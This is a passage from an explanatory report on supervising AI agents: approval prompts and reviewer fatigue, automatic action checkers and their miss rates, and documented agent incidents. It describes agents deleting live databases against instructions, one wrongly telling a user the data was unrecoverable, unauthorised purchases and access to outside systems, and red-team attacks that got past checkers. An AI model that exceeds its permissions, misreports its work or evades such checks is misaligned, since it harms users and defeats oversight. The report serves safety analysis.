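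A product may have a safeguard that its maker has not documented. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. According to the Zapier entry, the company supplied the information that a connected account's permissions limit the agent. Other entries may lack similar details because the companies did not reply. The entries may also overstate a product's protections, because the researchers did not test whether the documented safeguards work.

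Some entries may also be out of date. The AI Agent Index's entry for *watsonx Orchestrate* lists no apparent way to stop an agent once it is running. IBM now advertises the product as a single place to set access rules and guardrails for a company's agents and to trace their activity. These features don't necessarily let a customer stop a single run, so a buyer would still need to ask IBM or test it. Poor documentation is a problem even when a safeguard exists, because customers are unlikely to use a control they don't know about.

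### Supervised in design, alone in use

Thirteen of the 30 products are business platforms, and people supervise their agents much more closely during design than in use. An employee builds the agent on screen by choosing what starts it, which actions it can take and which guardrails apply. The employee makes most of the decisions at this stage, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2 of the autonomy scale. Once the company switches it on, the agent often works at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents can complete tasks this way with no one involved, including Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit.

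The safety of such an agent therefore depends heavily on what its designer anticipated. A clerk could test the invoice agent on 50 ordinary bills, see it pay them all correctly and switch it on. If the first forged bill arrives three months later, the only protection is the safeguards the clerk set up at the start. A chat user, by contrast, can change the next request after seeing a strange result.

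Business platforms generally leave these protections to the customer. Consumer products tend to have guardrails built in, while platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and AgentKit offer them as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but do not mention isolation. This flexibility is practical because a payment limit that suits a hospital would be useless to a café. But it also means two companies can run agents on the same product with very different protection.

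### What buyers can trace and stop

Surveys of buyers suggest that many have not set up these controls or cannot make them work across all their agents. Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals for *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (October 2026). Only 12.5% could consistently trace every agent's full path from instruction through tools to outcome. It would take 15.7% of respondents minutes to find out everything one agent did the day before, while 64.5% would need hours or days of manual work. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that started behaving unexpectedly. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application offline.

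Salt has a commercial interest in these results because it sells an agent security product. On 28 October, it announced an addition to the product called Autonomous Defense (Salt Security, 2026). The percentages may also be slightly low, because only 86% of respondents' organisations used agents. If respondents from the other 14% answered these questions too, the shares among organisations with agents could be as high as 14.5% for tracing and 20% for automatic stopping.

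The wording of the question matters more, because a company that can trace nine of its ten agents does not count towards the 12.5%. The Cloud Security Alliance asked a less demanding question and found that 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments. Cequence found that 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, nearly twice Salt's figure for automatic stopping. All these surveys come from security companies or their industry body, but even in the most favourable one, about a third had these capabilities.

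Two-thirds of the products in the Index document a way to stop the agent. This is compatible with Salt's 17.5% because the Index counts any stop control, including a button, which helps only after someone has noticed the problem. If at midnight the invoice agent starts paying bills twice, the clerk may not press the button until 9 a.m. Tracing the work is even harder when it crosses several products. In Salt's survey, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team designed. Each product may keep a good record of its own part, but someone has to combine those records.

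### Who is responsible for which safeguard

As the example of HubSpot's Breeze showed, a platform cannot foresee every use of an agent, and the deployer cannot inspect the model. The platform can provide separate accounts for agents, readable records and a button that stops a single run, but it doesn't know whether a $10,000 payment is routine for a particular customer or large enough to ruin it. The deployer knows this but doesn't know how the model will respond to an unusual invoice.

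Safety tests by the model's developer only partly fill this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. A deployer therefore needs tests of the whole agent, including its tools. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety reports for only four of the 30 products, and even those tests could not cover the combination of accounts and permissions each customer chooses.

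The platform in turn depends on the deployer to use the controls it provides. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but the assessment assumes a cooperative deployer. A platform could reduce this dependence by changing its defaults, for example by blocking all payments until the deployer sets a limit, though a busy manager might still set the limit far too high.

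## Human approval of each action and why it weakens

If a manager sets the invoice agent's payment limit too high, an approval prompt can still stop a bad payment, because the agent has to wait for a person's answer. This works only if the person reads the request and notices the problem, and people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

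### From request to answer

An approval prompt pauses the agent loop after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out. The software shows the request to the clerk, who reads it, judges whether the payment is right and clicks "allow" or "refuse". If the clerk allows it, the software makes the payment. If the clerk refuses, the software tells the model, which can then try something else. Many products also offer a third option, to allow this kind of action from now on without asking.

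The clerk can judge only what the prompt shows, which may be very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only "Allow this action?" A user can also understand a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some incidents involved both).

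People judge requests by rules of thumb. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 67% said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't stop the forged invoice. The clerk asked the agent to pay a supplier, so the payment fits the task, and a clerk who doesn't remember the old account number wouldn't notice that it had changed.

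The third answer can do the most damage because it removes later prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command.

### Why attention falls

When nearly every request is harmless, a person who approves everything without reading is nearly always right. Suppose one in 500 of the invoice agent's payments is wrong. At 30 seconds per request, a clerk needs more than four hours to check all 500. A clerk who approves them all unread finishes in a few minutes and gets 499 right, and may not hear about the mistake until a supplier complains weeks later. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that approving actions defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds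 I have to click something".

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about control-room operators who watch a machine do work they used to do by hand. She cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Requiring people to click "allow" has the same weakness, because they can do it without thinking about the action they are approving.

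Bainbridge also warned that operators who only watch lose the knowledge they need to notice a fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a clerk who processes every bill knows that the cleaning firm never charges more than $800. After a year of only approving the agent's payments, the clerk may no longer know what is normal. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades after Bainbridge's paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same problems remained.

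Approval prompts demand a response and arrive in the middle of other work. In this they may resemble computer security warnings, which people notice less the more often they see them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Since people tend to overstate their own diligence, respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

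If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about more actions can make the agent less safe. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 200 payments a day, of which four are wrong, and three of the wrong ones are among the 20 that are unusually large or go to a new account. A clerk who reviews only those 20 and catches two-thirds of the errors stops two bad payments, while a clerk who reviews all 200 and catches a quarter of the errors stops one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, where the safest policy is to ask about only some of the risky actions. The model assumes that fatigue works this way, so it can't show how quickly real people tire.

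### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how well people answer approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their answers to prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

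The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic checker, an AI model that reviews actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands that the checker blocked and refused only six that it allowed.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
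| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human and the checker to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from the checker's 89.0% to 89.6%. This gain is even smaller than the testers' overall record would suggest, because they refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is six commands, which is too few to be sure of the size of the difference. Still, the difference makes sense if the commands the checker missed were also harder for people to recognise.

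This calculation applies to a person who answers every prompt, as the testers did. Someone who sees only a few doubtful requests a day might read them much more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, some of the fall may have another cause, such as testers who clicked quickly from the start reaching 50 prompts sooner.

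Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment, and a shorter session would fix none of these problems.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post that announced the checker as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. The testers were not working on their own code, so they risked nothing, and a programmer guarding a company's customer database would probably be more careful. On the other hand, Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones. The catch rates also don't count false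 alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would score 100%.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the checker is better than a careful reviewer. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. The August post still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves. The experiment is good evidence of how people typically answer prompts, but weak evidence of how well they can answer them at their most careful.

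### A simulated day of email and travel

People did much better in an independent experiment that made the requests easier to judge. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required.

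The 59.6% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, partly because some of the overreach in Yan's study was harmless or even helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the blocking rate to 68%. Two other differences probably helped the participants. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, which gives a reviewer a reason to keep reading. The participants also answered only 18 prompts, at about eight seconds each.

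A company could copy the plain descriptions in Yan's study, but it could match the rate of bad requests only by running a much worse agent. Bainbridge considered making machines fail on purpose to keep operators attentive, but rejected the idea because people stop trusting such machines. Even under the favourable conditions of Yan's study, 12 of the 34 participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

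### Approval and bypass in everyday use

Claude Code records show that people also rarely refuse an action in real work. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post, compared with 93% in the earlier engineering post. The company suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that, however. If 97% of requests are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another way of building the feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they would notice a danger.

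The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the product not to ask again about commands. If the most impatient users turn prompts off, those who still see them are probably more careful than average.

### Whether supervision is disappearing or moving

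These figures could mean that people are giving up on supervising agents. They could also mean that people are moving their attention from single actions to plans and interruptions, which is how Anthropic interpreted its own records in February 2026. In that study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

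Both trends have other possible explanations. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved each action only because they hadn't changed the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, and they may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the beginning.

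Other data also suggest that people concentrate on what the agent should do and leave the details to it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. People who seemed to know the subject well delegated more. In a typical expert session, each instruction led to 12 actions, compared with about five in a novice session. This suggests that people don't delegate only out of carelessness, although a model made all these classifications by reading transcripts. The share of planning decisions people made also doesn't show how closely they checked what the agent did.

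Most of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues reported some other form of supervision. About 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 52% said they checked the result afterwards. The researchers recruited practitioners partly through professional contacts and online forums about agents, so the group may be more engaged than most users.

People pay much less attention to an agent during long turns. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, used Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work. It counted a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Among the shorter turns, 9% had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a turn, which ends when a person steps in and so can become long only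 if nobody does. Still, the longest turns lasted more than an hour, which is a long time for an agent to work before anyone corrects it.

The reasons people interrupt agents suggest that interruptions don't replace approval. In Anthropic's February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not a common reason, although some corrections may have prevented harm. People seem to interrupt mainly to improve the agent's work. This is useful supervision, but someone watching for a badly designed feature may not notice a command that deletes the wrong files.

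Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. About 11% of these stops are requests for approval or confirmation before an action. These questions may get more attention than routine prompts because they are rarer. But they depend on the agent recognising that an action is risky, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

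On balance, the evidence suggests that programmers still supervise the overall direction and quality of the work but no longer reliably check individual actions before they happen. This may be reasonable for much of programming, but it works less well for the invoice agent. The clerk might approve a sensible plan to check the week's bills against purchase orders and pay those that match. The plan wouldn't mention that one supplier's bank details had changed, and the clerk might interrupt too late to stop the payment.

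A company could keep approval prompts only for actions like that one, and have each prompt show the old account, the new account and the email that asked for the change. Someone other than the user may have to decide which actions qualify. Yan let another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who answered every prompt. Yan recruited some of them later and without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to more careful answers.

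Current products make this kind of selective approval difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to answering a stream of prompts was an automatic checker that users had little or no control over.

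## Automatic checks that replace human approval

A company can have an automatic checker, rather than a person, decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, where one Claude model requests actions and a separate one reviews them. Anthropic made auto mode the default in 2026.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code first applies any fixed rules the user or the company has written, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a person's approval. It then lets through most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits. The rest, including most commands and web requests, goes to the checker.

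The checker looks for actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that affect something outside the user's environment. It also judges whether the user authorised them. In Anthropic's example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

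The check has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information, reasoning step by step. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off in its automatic code reviewer, which misses slightly more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that interrupts them too often.

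Auto mode's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. If the invoice agent had a checker like this, the fraudulent line in a forged invoice could not influence the checker directly. But the checker would also have no record of where the new account number came from.

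If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said it ended such runs at the limit, but according to its current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An agent looking for a way around a block can therefore keep trying, and the checker has to catch every attempt.

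### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview on one subscription plan, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that on 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later. Those apps also serve people who don't write code, but the safety results Anthropic published with the change apply only to Claude Code.

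By late November, new versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, but organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start with human approval. Unattended runs also start without auto mode if nobody has chosen a mode for them. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the deployer has arranged another way to approve it.

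OpenAI released a similar checker for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks a person before it does anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720. In OpenAI's own tests on artificial cases, Auto-review blocked 90.3% of the actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted.

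Some companies have tried building their own checkers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. The engineer building it stopped when auto mode came out.

### How well the checker works

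Besides the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A grade of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The agent had done harm graded 7 or higher, without an explicit request, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

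These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose three of every 10,000 sessions did serious harm in both modes, and people ran 10,000 sessions in each. If the system flagged 48 manual sessions and 125 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if they ran longer and contained more commands that looked odd. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

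Users could also choose their mode at the time, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work on live systems, where it is easier to cause serious harm.

If the model that graded the sessions shares the checker's weaknesses, it will miss some of the harmful actions that the checker wrongly allowed. This would lower the figure for auto mode more than for manual approval, because the harm that remains in auto mode sessions is mostly harm that the checker failed to recognise.

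Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also looked for the checker's weaknesses. It worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo showed it some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the checker more information, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public place. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. The checker also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had missed before and missing about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to make the checker fail.

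Another outside test gives less information about the checker because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With no checker, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

The 17% miss rate from March comes from only 52 real mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed both the checker and the model it runs on. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A checker for the invoice agent could make the same mistake by treating an instruction to pay the cleaning firm as consent to use a new bank account. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found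 a far higher miss rate, 81%, in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they describe as a different workload from Anthropic's.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to having one model check another is that models with similar training may make the same mistakes. If an agent treats a request to tidy a folder as permission to delete its contents, a checker with similar training may interpret the request the same way. Auto mode's checker runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but if that model is unavailable, Claude Code may run the checker on the same model as the agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as a Codex agent too.

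Suppose a company uses two checkers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions, and runs an action only if both allow it. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the first checker misses 100. How much protection the second adds depends on how many of those 100 it catches.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous actions that pass both, out of 1,000 | Combined miss rate |
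|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 | 1% |
| 30% | 30 | 3% |
| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100 | 10% |

The second checker is 90% accurate in every row, so testing it alone would not show which row applies. The company would have to test both checkers on the same actions and count the misses they share. It would also have to accept more false alarms. If each checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together could block up to 0.8%.

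The same reasoning applies to an agent and its checker. The agent already avoids many harmful actions, so the dangerous actions that reach the checker are mostly ones the agent misjudged. A test with artificial attacks may therefore overstate the checker's protection. In Anthropic's March tests, the checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, compared with 17% of the real mistakes. Part of this gap could exist because the agent and the checker misjudge the same actions. But the real cases also often depended on what the user had consented to, which is probably harder to judge than whether data is leaving the company.

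### Making checkers fail differently

A company can reduce the overlap between the agent's mistakes and the checker's by giving the checker a different task. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish its work is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, while the checker only has to decide whether a particular action should run. Even if the same model does both jobs, it may make different mistakes in each.

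Showing the checker what a command does can also help, because the effects can depend on instructions stored in the project. A command to clear out temporary files might delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command without network access and gives the checker a short report of the effects, such as deleted files or attempts to connect to the internet. If the checker blocks the command, the system restores the saved copy.

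Wu and colleagues tested the system on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and on 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. Harm still occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the checker wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. They also found that giving a checker predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while giving it observed effects reduced both. The method would not work for the invoice agent's payments, because restoring the workspace would not bring the money back.

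Fixed rules do not depend on a model's judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation on configuring auto mode, a rule refusing an action takes effect before the action reaches the checker, and the checker cannot override the rule. Engineers at Nuro use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands. But someone has to foresee a danger to write a rule against it, and a rule that matches particular wording can miss the same command written another way.

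People can review rare cases, as long as the checker isn't the only thing selecting them. If the clerk sees only the payments the checker flags, they can correct false alarms but will never see a bad payment that the checker allowed. A fixed rule that sends every change of bank details to the clerk avoids this problem. Claude Code allows such rules, which force an approval prompt even in auto mode.

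Some customers in Vorwerck's article combine these methods. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they may be more careful than most.

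### Who supervises the checker

In Claude Code, the user can see a list of recently blocked actions and approve one so the agent can retry it. This helps with false alarms, but the list does not include dangerous actions that the checker allowed.

The company's administrators can add rules or switch auto mode off, but a programmer can add exceptions that override some of the company's blocks in the checker. Any block that must always hold has to go into the fixed rules or a stricter category that no exception can override.

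Claude Code can also draft the description of which systems the checker should trust, based on the project's files and recent commands. A person must accept or discard the whole draft but can edit individual entries later. This means the supervised product helps write its own checker's instructions, and a busy user may accept them as readily as any other prompt.

The developer writes the default rules and can compare results across many customers. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review approves requests and how often users override it, and has both people and AI systems try to fool it. Some of these attempts succeeded, and OpenAI says it is working on fixes. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless. Outsiders can read the reviewer's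 default policy, which OpenAI publishes, but they cannot see how the reviewer applies it in customers' private sessions.

A deployer can look for misses itself by reviewing a random sample of the actions the checker allowed, but this is slow when mistakes are rare. If one in 500 of the invoice agent's allowed payments is wrong and the clerk reviews 20 a week, the clerk will find a wrong one every 25 weeks on average, and an unpaid supplier will probably complain sooner than that.

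## Failures in use and how they were discovered

The best-documented failures of AI agents in commercial use are deletions of live systems, probably because they are hard to overlook. A wrong payment can go unnoticed for months, but a business that loses its customer records usually finds out quickly. The deletions are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when an agent has too much access, but weaker evidence about mistakes that are harder to notice.

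### Deletions in live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a live database while working with Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, but it still had access to the database. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Lemkin was supervising it through instructions, which a model may not follow. He needed access permissions that would have blocked the deletion.

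Lemkin posted about the loss on 18 July. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself after the agent told him he couldn't restore the database. A user who believed the agent might not have tried. Replit offered Lemkin a refund and, according to SFist (2025), announced that it would separate development databases from live ones.

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers. Participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds to answer a single approval prompt, so a person watching a live record would have had almost no chance to intervene. Only a safeguard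 that applied before the deletion, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have helped.

Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club. The data was recovered, but the site now pays about 10% more for its hosting on Amazon Web Services. The site's operator published an account of the incident, which the AI Incident Database has collected.

AWS had an interruption in December 2025, and published accounts differ on the cause. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Reuters, the newspaper said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours.

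Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

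The two accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption are largely compatible. An engineer's permissions could have been too broad, and an agent using them could have chosen a destructive way to do its job. Amazon is right that the same permissions would have been dangerous with any tool, but this doesn't show whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

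By default, Kiro requests authorisation before every action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. An engineer may therefore have approved the deletion or changed the default. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems, which suggests that one person's judgement had been enough before. Neither account reports who noticed the interruption or how quickly.

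### A purchase and a forum post

Agents have also failed at everyday tasks. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists an unauthorised $31.43 transaction by Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser for its user. A rule requiring approval only for large payments would probably have let such a small one through. If an agent doesn't ask for approval, the user might learn of the payment only from a bank statement.

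An engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a staff forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's explicit approval. A colleague who followed the advice exposed sensitive data to other staff for about two hours, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by the software vendor Oso. The engineer was the natural supervisor but had no chance to check the answer before it appeared. Blocking the agent from changing data systems would not have prevented the exposure, because the agent only posted a message.

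### Failures in developers' tests and training

Developers also run agents in their own tests and training, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Failures there show how long a developer can remain unaware of what its own agent has done, though not how often customers' agents go wrong. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

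Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

Better use of existing records might shorten these delays. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own tests. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, agents that hid their actions would be less likely to appear in the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

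### From the action to discovery and disclosure

Ordinary companies, too, often take hours or days to detect and respond to security incidents involving agents, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). One reason is that standard security alerts look for unusual volume or speed, or known attack patterns. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* explains that an agent can exceed its task without showing any of these signs. If the invoice agent paid a forged bill, the bank would see a valid login and an ordinary amount.

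Periodic monitoring adds to the delay. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 59% of organisations monitored their agents mainly at intervals. With weekly checks, a wrong payment could go unnoticed for six days. Investigators then have to reconstruct what happened, which most respondents in Salt Security's survey said would take hours or days for a single agent.

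Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. This includes the time companies took to notice and the time they took to publish, so it doesn't show which caused most of the delay. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause.

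### Thirty incidents or two-thirds of companies

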